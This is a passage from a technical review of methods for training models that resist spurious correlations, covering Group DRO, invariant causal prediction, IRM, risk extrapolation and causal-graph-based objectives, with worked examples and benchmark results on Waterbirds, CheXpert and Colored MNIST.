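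Gourabathina and colleagues also simulated a case in which one feature went with a positive label in the known groups but a negative label in the unknown group, and a second feature did the reverse. In 12 settings, Group DRO lowered accuracy on the unknown group by 6 to 40 points compared with average-loss training. But the team gave the unknown group no weight in Group DRO's training. In practice, unrecognised people are usually scattered among the known groups, so a model still learns something from them.

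The results on real data are more encouraging. The team revealed only one attribute to the developer but also measured accuracy on groups defined by other attributes. On CheXpert, with only race known, worst-group accuracy was 69.6% for Group DRO and 41.7% for average-loss training. On a set of online comments, with only mentions of Black people known, the corresponding figures were 66.7% and 48.0%. An incomplete set of groups can still be useful, at least when the known and unknown groups have related problems.

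### Uncertain and inferred groups

Even when the developer has chosen the right attribute, its value may be unclear. Some Waterbirds backgrounds, for example, contain both land and water. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, assign such a picture partly to each group. They train a classifier on a small set of pictures with labeled backgrounds and use its probabilities as weights. If the classifier gives a landbird's background a 70% probability of being land, the picture's loss gets a weight of 0.7 in the landbird-on-land group and 0.3 in the landbird-on-water group.

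The method's worst-group accuracy was 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, compared with 90.7% and 88.7% for Group DRO. These differences are within the variation between runs. It is more impressive that the method needs far fewer group labels. On CelebA, it reached 89.4% with group labels for only 988 images, while Group DRO used them for all 182,637 training and validation images.

Alloula's team tested the effect of wrong group labels by replacing some of the A-and-Y labels with random ones. Performance dropped noticeably once more than 10% were random. With half of them random, accuracy for the worse value of S averaged 0.741, still better than the 0.705 from average-loss training. This is probably because resampling with half-random labels weakens the shortcut but leaves it useful to the model. Equal resampling of perfectly labeled groups makes A match Y in 50% of examples, compared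 with 87.5% in the original data. With half the group labels random, A matches Y in about 69% of examples, halfway between the two.

Other methods try to infer the groups without any group labels for the training data. They often assume that networks learn shortcuts early, so that early mistakes reveal the examples where the shortcut fails. Joshi and colleagues tested this assumption by making a shortcut harder to learn. They added objects to photographs of places, so that sports equipment, for example, usually appeared in recreational scenes. The equipment was always a golf ball in the easy version, but could be a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball in the harder one.

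One inference method, Just Train Twice, gives extra weight to examples a first model got wrong. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 63.5% in the easy version to 55.8% in the harder one. SPARE, another inference method, fell from 66.3% to 62.2%, while a third rose slightly. Equal balancing with true group labels improved from 64.4% to 69.9%. The inference methods more often misclassified exceptions as ordinary examples in the harder version, because the network was already using some genuine features when its mistakes were identified.

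Adding groups has mixed effects. In Alloula's experiments, randomly splitting the A-and-Y groups further made no significant difference. Joshi and colleagues found that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was at most 5 points on datasets with four groups, nearly 10 points with eight, and 18 points with sixteen. Their extra groups contained new kinds of exceptions, some very rare, rather than random splits of existing groups. The datasets also differed in other ways, so the number of groups may not fully explain the larger gaps.

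### When the gap has another cause

Alloula's experiments involve only one kind of cause, a spurious correlation created by the selection of the training data. The team also knew which attribute was spurious and what the unbiased data should look like, which a developer rarely knows. They found a similar pattern when they repeated the digit experiment with a weaker correlation, in which A matched Y in 77.5% of examples instead of 87.5%, but this still tested the same kind of cause.

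For other causes, a different grouping might be best, or none might help. If a model does badly on women because the training data has too few of them, grouping by sex is sensible, and Weng and colleagues found that the share of women in training mattered for some diseases. If doctors miss a disease more often in women, some labels will be wrong however the data is grouped. Even balancing the label against the right attribute can fail if the causal graph has a different shape.

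Training also cannot replace the work of finding the cause. Someone had to notice the drains and then label them. In Alloula's experiment, only 4,862 images had pacemaker labels, and balancing the data for sex and disease reduced the number to 3,225. Drains and pacemakers are visible, but Olesen and colleagues warn that other shortcuts may not be visible to the human eye.

Alloula and colleagues advise developers to keep measuring performance for the people they are concerned about, but to investigate the cause of a disparity before using those same groups in training. They add that it may be better not to intervene at all when nobody knows whether the recorded attributes are related to the cause. That seems too cautious as a general rule. Grouping by S lowered accuracy by only about one point on average in their experiments, while Gourabathina's team saw a 28-point gain on CheXpert from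 grouping by a single known attribute. A developer with a labeled validation set could try both groupings and compare them with average-loss training, as long as the validation data does not contain the same shortcut.

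## Looking for causal predictors by comparing groups

Reweighting uses the groups to decide how much each example should count. Researchers can also compare the groups with each other. If one feature predicts the label well in one hospital and badly in the next, while another works equally well in both, the second seems safer to rely on. Several training methods build on this comparison, and their inventors hoped it would find the causes of the label. (Papers on these methods usually call the groups environments.)

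### Invariant causal prediction

An intervention on one variable leaves the other mechanisms alone. So if two groups differ only because something intervened on variables other than the label Y, the relation between Y and its direct causes is the same in both. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure. Its user does not need to know what the interventions were or which variables they changed, as long as none of them acted on Y. In its linear form, it has four steps:

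1. Choose a set of features and fit a linear regression of Y on them.
2. Test whether the same coefficients fit every group and whether the errors have the same distribution in every group.
3. Repeat this for every possible set of features, including the empty set, and keep the sets that pass.
4. Report only the features that appear in all the sets that passed.

Suppose X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, with noise of variance 1 added at each step. The groups differ only in X₁, which has variance 1 in the first group and 4 in the second.

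| Features used | Coefficients, group 1 | Coefficients, group 2 | Error variance | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 2 and 5 | No |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 and 0.83 | No |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes |

The last row shows why step 4 is necessary. X₂ is an effect of Y, yet the set containing both features is perfectly stable across these groups. Stability is therefore evidence of causation but not proof. Only X₁ appears in both sets that passed, so the procedure reports X₁.

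If the assumptions hold, then with high probability every variable the procedure selects is a direct cause of Y. However, it often selects very few variables. If the groups do not differ, the empty set also passes, so the procedure selects nothing.

Peters and colleagues give examples from experiments in which biologists knocked out genes. In one, a gene's activity varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, so the empty set of predictors failed. The difference was no longer significant after accounting for a second gene's activity, so that second gene is a candidate cause of the first one's activity.

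The number of sets to test doubles with every added feature, so 20 features require about a million tests. The procedure also needs features that could plausibly be causes, which rules out single pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to avoid both problems.

### The linear example

The paper's main example appeared earlier, as a case where no mixture of the groups leads to the causal rule. X₁ is noise with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus more noise with variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1. One group has σ² = 10 and the other has σ² = 20. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1. Regressing Y on X₂ alone gives σ²/(σ² + ½). Regressing Y on both gives 1/(σ² + 1) for X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X₂.

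| Regression | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both: coefficient of X₁ | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| Both: coefficient of X₂ | 0.909 | 0.952 |

The regression of Y on X₁ alone is the only one whose coefficients are the same in both groups, and X₁ is the cause of Y. Invariant causal prediction would reject even this regression, because its error variance is 10 in one group and 20 in the other. IRM requires only that the average of Y for given features be the same in every group, so the noise around that average may vary.

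On the training groups, the stable rule does much worse than the average-loss rule. Its losses are 10 and 20, while the average-loss rule, which relies mostly on X₂, has losses of 0.92 and 0.96. The stable rule does better only when something disturbs X₂. In a new group with σ² = 10, where the noise in X₂ has variance 1,000, the average-loss rule has a loss of about 879 and the stable rule still has a loss of 10.

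### The constraint and the penalty

IRM divides the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a last layer w, which turns those features into a prediction. It solves

min over Φ and w of Σ_g R_g(w∘Φ), subject to: w minimises R_g(w∘Φ) for every group g.

The constraint means no group could do better by replacing the shared last layer with its own. In the linear example, a representation that keeps only X₁ satisfies it, because multiplying X₁ by 1 is best in both groups. A representation that keeps both features violates it, because the two groups would choose different coefficients. A representation that keeps nothing also satisfies the constraint, but its losses total 60, compared with 30 for X₁, so the first part of the formula rules it out.

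This is hard to solve, because checking the constraint means solving another minimisation for every group. The practical version, called IRMv1, fixes the last layer at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

min over Φ of Σ_g [R_g(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_g(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)²].

If the slope for a group is not zero, that group would benefit from scaling all the predictions up or down. For the rule a·X₁ + b·X₂, the slope works out as

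2σ²[(a + b)² + b² − (a + b) − b] + 2b².

This can be zero for both values of σ² only if the bracketed term and b² are both zero, which means b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. The loss is lower at a = 1, so the penalty does single out the causal rule here.

However, λ has to be large. At the average-loss solution, the slopes are 0.59 and −0.59, so the total penalty is only 0.69λ. The causal rule has no penalty, but its losses add up to 28 more. It scores better than the average-loss rule only if λ is above 41, and even then a rule between the two scores better than both.

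### Which groups to compare

The choice of groups matters as much here as it does for Group DRO, but the requirements are different. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that splitting a dataset at random gives groups with the same distribution, which leaves no differences to compare. Splitting it by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations or destroy the stable relation.

In the extreme case where groups are split by label, each group contains a single label, so any feature that doesn't fully determine the label relates to it differently in each group. A good but imperfect feature then fails the comparison along with the shortcut. Groups defined by both label and background, which suit Group DRO, can therefore be a bad choice for IRM.

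A grouping that does not help reweighting may still help an invariance method. In the experiments by Alloula's team, grouping by the attribute S did not help reweighting, but the shortcut was more reliable for one value of S than for the other. An invariance method needs this kind of difference. None of the methods the team tested uses it.

### Negative weights

Group DRO guards against every mixture of the training groups. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, extend the worst-group objective to weights below zero. Their method, risk extrapolation (REx), minimises

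max Σ_g λ_g R_g(θ), where the weights λ_g add up to 1 and none is below λ_min.

The maximum puts the lowest allowed weight on every group except the worst one. With m groups, it equals

(1 − mλ_min) × (largest loss) + λ_min × (sum of the losses).

For group losses of 0.2 and 0.9 and a minimum weight of −1, the objective is 3 × 0.9 − 1.1 = 1.6. This gives the smaller loss a weight of −1 and the larger loss a weight of 2. With a minimum weight of 0, the objective is 0.9, the ordinary worst-group value.

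The purpose of negative weights is to cover changes larger than any seen in training. Arjovsky's team had tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The model must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong. Each digit is red or green, and the colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training group, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test group. Mixtures with ordinary weights cover only the range from 80% to 90%. Weights of 8 and −7 give 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%, which is the test group. (Some choices of negative weights would imply negative probabilities for some examples, so not every extrapolated group could exist.)

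Krueger and colleagues found a second version simpler and more stable. It penalises the variance of the group losses:

min over θ of β × Var(R₁, …, R_m) + Σ_g R_g(θ).

A high β pushes the losses towards equality, as does a very negative λ_min. Both versions can therefore give a better score to a model that is worse for one group and better for none. With β = 10, losses of 0.2 and 0.9 have a variance of 0.1225 and give an objective of 2.3, while losses of 0.9 and 0.9 give a lower objective of 1.8. As a fairness criterion, this would be levelling down. REx is designed to accept higher training losses because a very low loss in one group may come from a shortcut that happens to work well there.

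The table shows their accuracies on Colored MNIST in per cent.

| Method | Training groups | Test group |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| REx, negative weights | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| REx, variance penalty | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Network trained without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |

A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. The invariance methods come fairly close to this, while Group DRO does almost as badly as average-loss training. But Arjovsky's team had chosen IRM's settings partly by accuracy on the test group, and the REx experiments reused those settings. A developer could not use accuracy on an unknown future group to choose settings.

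### When equal losses find the wrong model

Krueger's team proved that equal losses can be enough to recover the causes of Y in a linear model if there are groups in which each feature has been set to three different values. The proof also assumes that the data include all the direct causes of Y, that no intervention acts on Y, and that the noise in Y is the same in every group.

The assumption about noise turns out to be crucial. For the rule a·X₁ + b·X₂ in a model with the same arrows as the linear example, the expected squared error is

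(a + b − 1)² × Var(X₁) + (b − 1)² × Var(noise in Y) + b² × Var(noise in X₂).

If only the noise in X₂ differs between groups, the losses are equal only if b = 0. The best rule then has a = 1, which is the causal rule. If only the noise in Y differs, equality requires b = 1, and the best rule then has a = 0, so it predicts the cause entirely from its effect.

In the linear example, the variances of X₁ and of the noise in Y both rise from 10 to 20, while the variance of the noise in X₂ stays at 1. Equal losses then require both b = 1 and a + b = 1, so a = 0, and the rule's loss is 1 in both groups. Requiring full equality therefore selects X₂, the feature that IRM was designed to reject.

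Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated coefficients in the simplest version of the task.

| What differs between groups | Coefficients | IRM | REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the effects of Y | Causes | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Noise in the effects of Y | Effects | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Noise in Y | Causes | 0.005 | 0.039 |
| Noise in Y | Effects | 0.103 | 19.152 |

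Subtracting the variance of Y from each group's loss did not solve the problem. In the linear example, a constant prediction has a loss equal to the variance of Y, so it scores zero in every group after the subtraction, and an objective that rewards equal losses would favour it. Subtracting only the noise in Y, 10 and 20, would lead to the causal rule, but a developer would already need to know what causes Y to know those numbers.

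REx's variance penalty clearly outperformed IRM on Colored MNIST when the mix of digits or colours also differed between the training groups. In such cases, the model has to do well on inputs that were rare in training, as well as learn the stable relation.

### A penalty that accepts unstable rules

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that IRMv1 can accept rules that are not invariant. They reduced Colored MNIST to two features. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ represents the shape and differs from Y in 10% of examples in every group. X₂ represents the colour and differs from Y in 20% of examples in the first training group, 25% in the second and 90% in the new group. The loss is half the squared error.

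| Rule | Training group 1 | Training group 2 | New group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, linear last layer | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the full constraint, the model sensibly predicts 0.8 or −0.8 according to X₁. With the linear-last-layer version, which IRMv1 approximates, it predicts 0.96 if both features are +1 but only 0.29 if X₁ is +1 and X₂ is −1. These predictions depend on the colour, X₂, even more than those of the average-loss rule do.

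This happens because the penalty measures only whether a group would benefit from scaling all its predictions. Among the examples where this rule predicts 0.29, the average label is 0.38 in the first group and 0.50 in the second, so the relation between prediction and label is not stable across groups. But where the rule predicts 0.96, the averages are 0.95 and 0.93, and the errors cancel out, so scaling the predictions up or down would not help either group. Adding more groups of the same kind would not fix this, as long as X₂ differs from Y in fewer than 28% of examples in each.

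This fault in the penalty has only a modest practical effect here. All three trained rules make the same yes-or-no decisions and are right 90% of the time in the new group. They differ only in confidence. When Kamath's team trained networks on the corresponding coloured digits, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as average-loss training.

Their second counterexample also affects the full constraint. It has two features, each with a stable relation to the label, but no invariant rule can use both. Using the first gives a loss of 0.47 in every group. Using the second gives a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between groups from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training groups, IRM picks the second feature, although the first has a lower worst-case loss. The difference is at most 0.03, so the example matters more for the logical point that a rule can be invariant without its loss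 being invariant.

Sampling error is probably the bigger problem in practice, because exact invariance almost never holds in a finite dataset. In one example with three groups, changing the features' error rates by at most half a percentage point left the linear version with only one acceptable rule, which was to predict 0 for everyone. A penalty with a moderate λ can tolerate small violations, but there is no principled way to choose λ.

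In IRM's favour, Kamath and colleagues also proved that if the features take finitely many values and the groups vary smoothly enough along some underlying scale, two training groups are almost always enough to identify the rules that are invariant along the whole scale. This result applies to the full IRM constraint, the version that is hard to train.

### More shortcuts than groups

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many groups IRM needs. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and others have one that changes between groups. If the data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more groups than changing features. With fewer groups, or an equal number, it generally relies on the changing features.

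For example, suppose there are two training groups and two shortcuts. The shortcuts average 1 and 3 for waterbirds in the first group and 3 and 1 in the second, with the signs reversed for landbirds and equal noise everywhere. Neither shortcut is stable, but their sum averages 4 for waterbirds in both groups. IRM can therefore use the sum, which lowers the training loss. If the waterbird averages were −1 and −3 in a new group, the sum would predict the wrong bird. A third training group with averages of 2 and 1 would have shown that the sum is unstable. Images may contain many such features, but a medical dataset might come from only three or four hospitals.

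Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged that the number of groups their theorem required was pessimistic, but said two were often enough in their experiments. Rosenfeld's team proved a more worrying result for nonlinear models. They constructed a predictor that uses only stable features on nearly all the training data but switches to the average-loss rule on inputs unlike the training data. Its penalty is almost zero, so it scores almost the same on the objective as the right predictor. In a new group that differs enough from the training data, it behaves like a predictor trained on average loss, and if the shortcuts reverse there, it can be wrong on nearly every example.

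Their results carry over to REx and similar methods. The nonlinear theorem proves that bad solutions exist and score well, but it doesn't prove that training finds them. Kamath's team also notes that the construction needs groups that barely overlap, so that a network can tell which kind of data it has already seen.

### What the methods achieve on ordinary data

The gains mostly disappear on benchmarks without a deliberately built-in shortcut. Krueger's team ran REx on four datasets from DomainBed, a test suite that requires methods to be tuned without access to the test group. REx, IRM and average-loss training scored within 1.4 points of each other on each dataset. Even on Colored MNIST, all three scored about 52% when averaged over several choices of test group, barely better than guessing.

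One reason both penalties can fail also affected Group DRO. Once a large network fits every training example, its group losses are nearly equal and nearly flat, so the penalties vanish even though the network still uses the shortcut. On Colored MNIST, researchers had to increase the penalty after the network had learned useful features but before it began to memorise examples.

Recent work has not changed this picture much. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which covers data pooled from several sources, cites a study of language inference that found little gain over average-loss training outside artificial settings. The paper also describes a repair for cases where the stable features already determine the label, so that a model could keep a shortcut without violating the constraint. The repair limits how much information the representation keeps. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) deliberately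 varied the strength of the shortcuts between training sets, because IRM depends on that variation. Developers with ordinary text would have to find groups whose shortcuts differ in strength.

In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) more optimistically states that IRM recovers the causal features if the groups are diverse enough. But Rosenfeld's theorem suggests that enough diversity may require more groups than anyone has. Fokoué also treats any feature with an invariant relation to the label as causal, but the table for invariant causal prediction shows that such a feature need not be causal.

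David Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of IRM, still defends the principle behind it. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) argues that truth has more to do with what stays the same across situations than with what is probable in one of them. If the largest source in a training corpus said that Berlin was the capital of France and every other source disagreed, a reader should believe the others. He concedes that the evidence favoring IRM over average-loss training was limited, partly because single labels carry so little information, and that there is no recipe for choosing the groups. He now looks to language models, which could be tested after training to see whether their answers stay the same across situations. His assessment seems fair, since the principle is sound but the training methods built on it are unreliable.

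### The cause of the label or the cause of the gap

These methods can provide evidence about the causes of a label, and invariant causal prediction is the most careful of them. With images, even a method that succeeded completely would usually find stable features rather than causes of the label. For example, the pixels that show a gull's beak are an effect of the bird being a gull, but a good invariance method should still use them.

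Finding the cause of the label may not reduce a disparity between groups. In the linear example, the average-loss rule has losses of 0.92 and 0.96 in the two groups, while the causal rule has losses of 10 and 20. The larger gap comes from the extra noise in Y in the second group, which IRM is designed to ignore. Invariant causal prediction's test does fail because of the unequal errors, but the failure does not identify the reason.

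REx penalizes the gap between group losses, and it does not separate the possible causes of that gap any better than other objectives based on group losses. At clinics A and B, the losses are equal only if the constant prediction θ is 2. Both clinics then have a loss of 5, compared with 2 at A and 4 at B under the worst-group objective. As before, the result does not depend on why B's readings vary more.

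Comparing groups is most useful when the gap comes from a shortcut. In CheXpert's chest X-rays, a drain was a stronger sign of a collapsed lung in women than in men. An invariance method could in principle detect that difference and rely less on drains. But genuine signs of disease can also vary in strength between groups. In the earlier example of two clinics, a shadow on an X-ray meant disease much more often in one than in the other, only because the disease was more common there. IRM would treat the shadow the same way as the drain. To keep the shadow and discard the drain, a developer has to know that the disease causes the shadow and that doctors insert the drain.

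## Training with a stated causal graph

A developer who knows that a disease causes the shadow on an X-ray, and that doctors insert the drain, can draw this as a causal graph and use it in training. The graph splits the process behind the data into separate mechanisms, each describing how one variable depends on its direct causes. The developer can then choose which mechanisms may change in the worst case and which must stay fixed.

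### Limiting what the worst case can change

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, let only the distribution of the features change. They write the feature distribution of the whole population as

P_X = α × Q₀ + (1 − α) × Q₁,

where Q₀ describes a subpopulation that nobody has identified and α is its share. They assume only that α is at least some minimum, α₀. If L(x) is the model's expected loss on people with features x, the objective is

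min over θ of [max over Q₀ of the average of L(X) when X comes from Q₀].

The chance of each label for given features is the same in every subpopulation, as in the graph for covariate shift.

CVaR also protects unidentified groups of a minimum size, but it can select examples by their labels as well as their features. Suppose X is 1 for half of a population and 0 for the other half, and the best predictions are wrong 50% of the time when X = 1 and 10% of the time when X = 0, or 30% overall. With α₀ = 0.2, the worst fifth under CVaR consists entirely of errors. Any model that is wrong at least 20% of the time gets the same score of 100%, so the objective can't be used to rank these models. If only the feature distribution may change, everyone in the worst fifth has X = 1, and the error rate in that fifth is 50%.

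The new objective is equal to

min over η of [(1/α₀) × average of max(L(X) − η, 0) + η],

which is the CVaR of the expected loss L(X) instead of the loss on each example. The difficulty is estimating L(x), because a dataset rarely contains two people with identical features. Duchi and colleagues assume that L(x) is similar for similar people, and they minimise an upper bound on the objective. Their guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows, though they found that the method did better in practice.

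Averaging over the labels removes the effect of bad luck, but not a difference in noise. If the only feature is which clinic a patient attends, the worst case is again clinic B and the answer is θ = 1, whether or not B's meter is faulty. The assumption about labels can also fail. In the paper's example, a model predicts reoffending from the type of crime, but income and location also matter and differ between racial groups. The paper extends the method to allow for some unmeasured differences of this kind.

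A developer may want to let some features change but not others. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020), the user names immutable variables Z, whose distribution stays fixed, and mutable variables W, whose distribution may change. The method then finds the subpopulation of a chosen size α with the highest average loss. If V stands for all the other variables, the new distribution has the form

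p(z) × q(w | z) × p(v | w, z), where q(w | z) is at most p(w | z)/α.

With no immutable variables, all the features mutable and the label as V, this is the worst case of Duchi and colleagues.

Even a change to one mechanism can be unrealistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) considers how often doctors order a test for sick and healthy patients. With no limit on the change, the worst case is that doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. The paper therefore describes the change with a few parameters and limits their size. For example, if doctors test 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, doubling the odds of a test in each group would raise these rates to 89% and 33%.

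Both methods evaluate a finished model. A developer could in principle train against the same worst case, but would need to find that case again as the model changes. Finding it even once can be computationally hard.

A similar limit can apply to the groups in Waterbirds. Group DRO guards against any mixture of the four combinations of bird and background, including one with no landbirds at all. If only the pairing rule can change, the proportions of the two types of bird stay fixed, and the worst-case loss is

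Σ_y P(y) × max_a R_{y,a}(θ),

where y is the type of bird and a is the background. Suppose 75% of the birds are landbirds, and a model gets 40% of landbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land wrong, with 10% errors in the other two groups. Group DRO's objective is 60%. If only the pairing can change, the worst case puts every bird on its unusual background, and the error rate is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 45%. Training would then also give considerable weight to errors on landbirds.

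### Which independence to enforce

A graph can also show how predictions should relate to an attribute A, such as a patient's sex or the background of a picture. Ideally, a prediction would stay the same if only A and the parts of the input it influences were different. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) calls this counterfactual invariance. Nobody observes both versions of an input, so training can only enforce a consequence of this invariance that is observable in the data.

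Developers usually do this by adding a penalty to the training loss. A penalty that compares all predictions for A = 0 with all predictions for A = 1 encourages predictions to be independent of A, which fairness researchers call demographic parity. A penalty that makes this comparison separately for each label encourages independence given the label, the idea behind equalised odds. The right choice depends on the causal direction between the input and the label.

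*Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) studies the case where the label causes the input. For example, pneumonia affects some parts of an X-ray and the patient's sex affects others. The parts that pneumonia affects depend on sex only if the disease is more common in one sex in the data. Among patients with the same diagnosis, these parts look the same for men and women. If a model uses only these parts, its predictions are therefore independent of sex given the label.

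Such a model generally does not satisfy plain independence. In the training data that Makar and D'Amour created, 79% of the women and 5% of the men had pneumonia. A detector that flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, regardless of sex, would flag 66% of these women and 13% of these men. A penalty for violating plain independence would push the model to equalize those rates, which it could do only by detecting pneumonia less well or by treating men and women differently.

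If the input causes the label, the answer can reverse. Suppose a shopping site shows half its reviews to generous readers and adds a footer to those reviews. Half of the reviews with the footer are clearly written, as are half of those without it. The table shows how many reviews the readers rate as helpful.

| | Clear review | Unclear review |
|---|---|---|
| Footer, generous readers | 90% | 50% |
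| No footer, other readers | 50% | 10% |

The footer predicts the rating but does not cause it. If a model uses only clarity, its predictions are independent of the footer, because clear reviews are equally common with and without it. But among reviews rated helpful, 64% of those with the footer are clear, compared with 83% of those without it. Reviews without the footer had stricter readers, so they needed clear writing more to be rated helpful. A penalty that enforces independence given the label would discourage the model from using clarity, the one feature it should use.

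*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* warns that methods designed for one causal structure may not work in another. The structure isn't always obvious from the dataset, since a recorded diagnosis may be a cause or an effect of the X-ray.

### What the right penalty guarantees

For tasks where the label causes the input, Makar and D'Amour prove that independence given the label makes a model's loss constant however often each attribute goes with each label. The proof is short:

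1. Let R_{y,a} be the model's expected loss on examples with label y and attribute a. A change in how often y and a occur together does not affect it.
2. The overall loss is the sum over labels of P(y) × [P(A = 0 | y) × R_{y,0} + P(A = 1 | y) × R_{y,1}].
3. If predictions are independent of A given the label, R_{y,0} = R_{y,1}.
4. The shares P(A = 0 | y) and P(A = 1 | y) add up to 1, so each bracket has the same value whatever they are.

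A model can have a constant but high loss, for example by ignoring its input. But Makar and D'Amour also prove that, if the model can recover the relevant parts of the input, the best model with a constant loss uses only those parts and satisfies independence given the label. The penalty usually lowers accuracy somewhat on the training distribution, where the shortcut works, but protects the model if the link with A changes.

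They tested this on CheXpert X-rays, which they sampled so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. Across six test sets, these shares ranged from 10% to 95%. A standard network performed best on the training mix, but its performance fell quickly as the mix changed.

The direct penalty compares men and women separately for each diagnosis. Only about two of the 64 images in a training batch showed men with pneumonia, so the penalty's estimates were unstable. Another version first weights each image by P(y) × P(a)/P(y, a), which makes diagnosis and sex independent, and then penalises any remaining link between sex and the network's internal representation. An image of a man with pneumonia gets a weight of 6.6, and one of a woman with pneumonia gets 0.38. This version was less accurate on the training mix than the standard network or the direct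 penalty, but more accurate on the test sets least like the training data.

### When balancing the data works

The same weights can balance the data without a penalty. This approach is common because it is simple, but Schrouff and colleagues show that whether it works also depends on the causal graph. They balanced the data for four tasks, then tested the models on data where the attribute and the label were unrelated.

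| Task | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with coloured noise | 88% | 84% |
| Digits with a second misleading feature | 65% | 56% |
| Digits where the label also affects the colour | 67% | 0% |
| Helpfulness of reviews | 58% | 40% |

The first task is the digit experiment described earlier, where balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84%. The team could recover the colour from the network's internal representation almost perfectly before balancing, but no better than by guessing afterwards.

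In the second task, each image also had a green cross on the left or right, and the cross's position was related to both the digit and the colour. Balancing the digit against the colour still left the model able to use the cross's position as a shortcut.

In the third task, the noise had one colour if the label and the attribute were both 0, and another colour otherwise. Even after balancing, the first colour appeared only with label 0. The test data did not have that link, so the first colour could also appear with label 1, and the network apparently got all such images wrong. The overall accuracy of 67% fits this explanation, since a network that was 90% accurate on three of four equal groups and always wrong on the fourth would score about that.

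Schrouff and colleagues changed common words in the reviews, such as "the", to "thexxxx" or "theyyyy" and made the ending correlate with the rating. They compared a model trained on fully balanced data with one trained on data balanced only by rating, which still contained this shortcut. Full balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9% to 40%, but accuracy on the training distribution was 57.4%, compared with 65.8% for the other model. They treat this as a large loss of accuracy. However, each of these last two figures comes from that model's own training distribution, and the less balanced model could use the shortcut on its distribution. On data without the shortcut, the fully balanced model was slightly more accurate, at 58.3% compared with 55.8%.

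### Why balancing is not the same as deleting an arrow

In Waterbirds, balancing has the same effect as deleting the arrow that makes the attribute and the label correlate. The shopping site example shows why the two can differ.

To delete the arrow into the footer, the site could add footers by coin flip. Half the reviews with a footer would still be clear, as would half of those without one. Balancing instead gives equal weight to the four combinations of footer and rating. Clear reviews then make up 40% of the reviews with a footer and 60% of those without one, so balancing creates a link between the footer and clarity. The rating depends on both the writing and the readers, and weighting reviews by their ratings makes these two causes correlated.

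The footer also remains useful to the model. In the balanced data, readers rate 79% of clear reviews with a footer as helpful, compared with 70% of those without one. This gap is much smaller than the original one between 90% and 50%.

Balancing can therefore undermine a penalty that the developer adds later. On the original reviews, a penalty that enforces plain independence would leave the model free to use clarity. On the balanced reviews, the same penalty would discourage the model from using clarity, because clarity is now related to the footer. In Schrouff and colleagues' experiment on reviews, a strong enough penalty on the original data made accuracy almost the same regardless of how closely the altered words were related to the rating. With balanced data, penalties of medium strength made accuracy less even, and the models were generally less accurate.

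On the digit tasks, where the label causes the image, training on the balanced data was combined with a penalty that encourages independence given the label. The penalty made little difference on the simple task and greatly improved worst-group accuracy when the label also affected the colour. With the green cross, it reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, probably because the network came to rely on the cross alone.

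The team suggests that developers who don't know the graph can use such results as clues. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67%, which still left a large gap. Starting from a network trained on other images raised it to 73%, so a poor internal representation was only part of the problem. Training on the original data with the penalty almost eliminated the difference in error rates between men and women, but worst-group accuracy averaged only 15%. With error rates nearly equal, the model must have done about as badly on the other sex with the same hair colour, which is an example of levelling down. The team concluded that some other attribute was probably involved, although they found no obvious candidate.

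### Measuring similarity with a causal graph

A graph can also define which people count as similar. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, start from individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar decisions. Their example has the equations

education = sex + academic talent

income = sex + 2 × education + earning talent,

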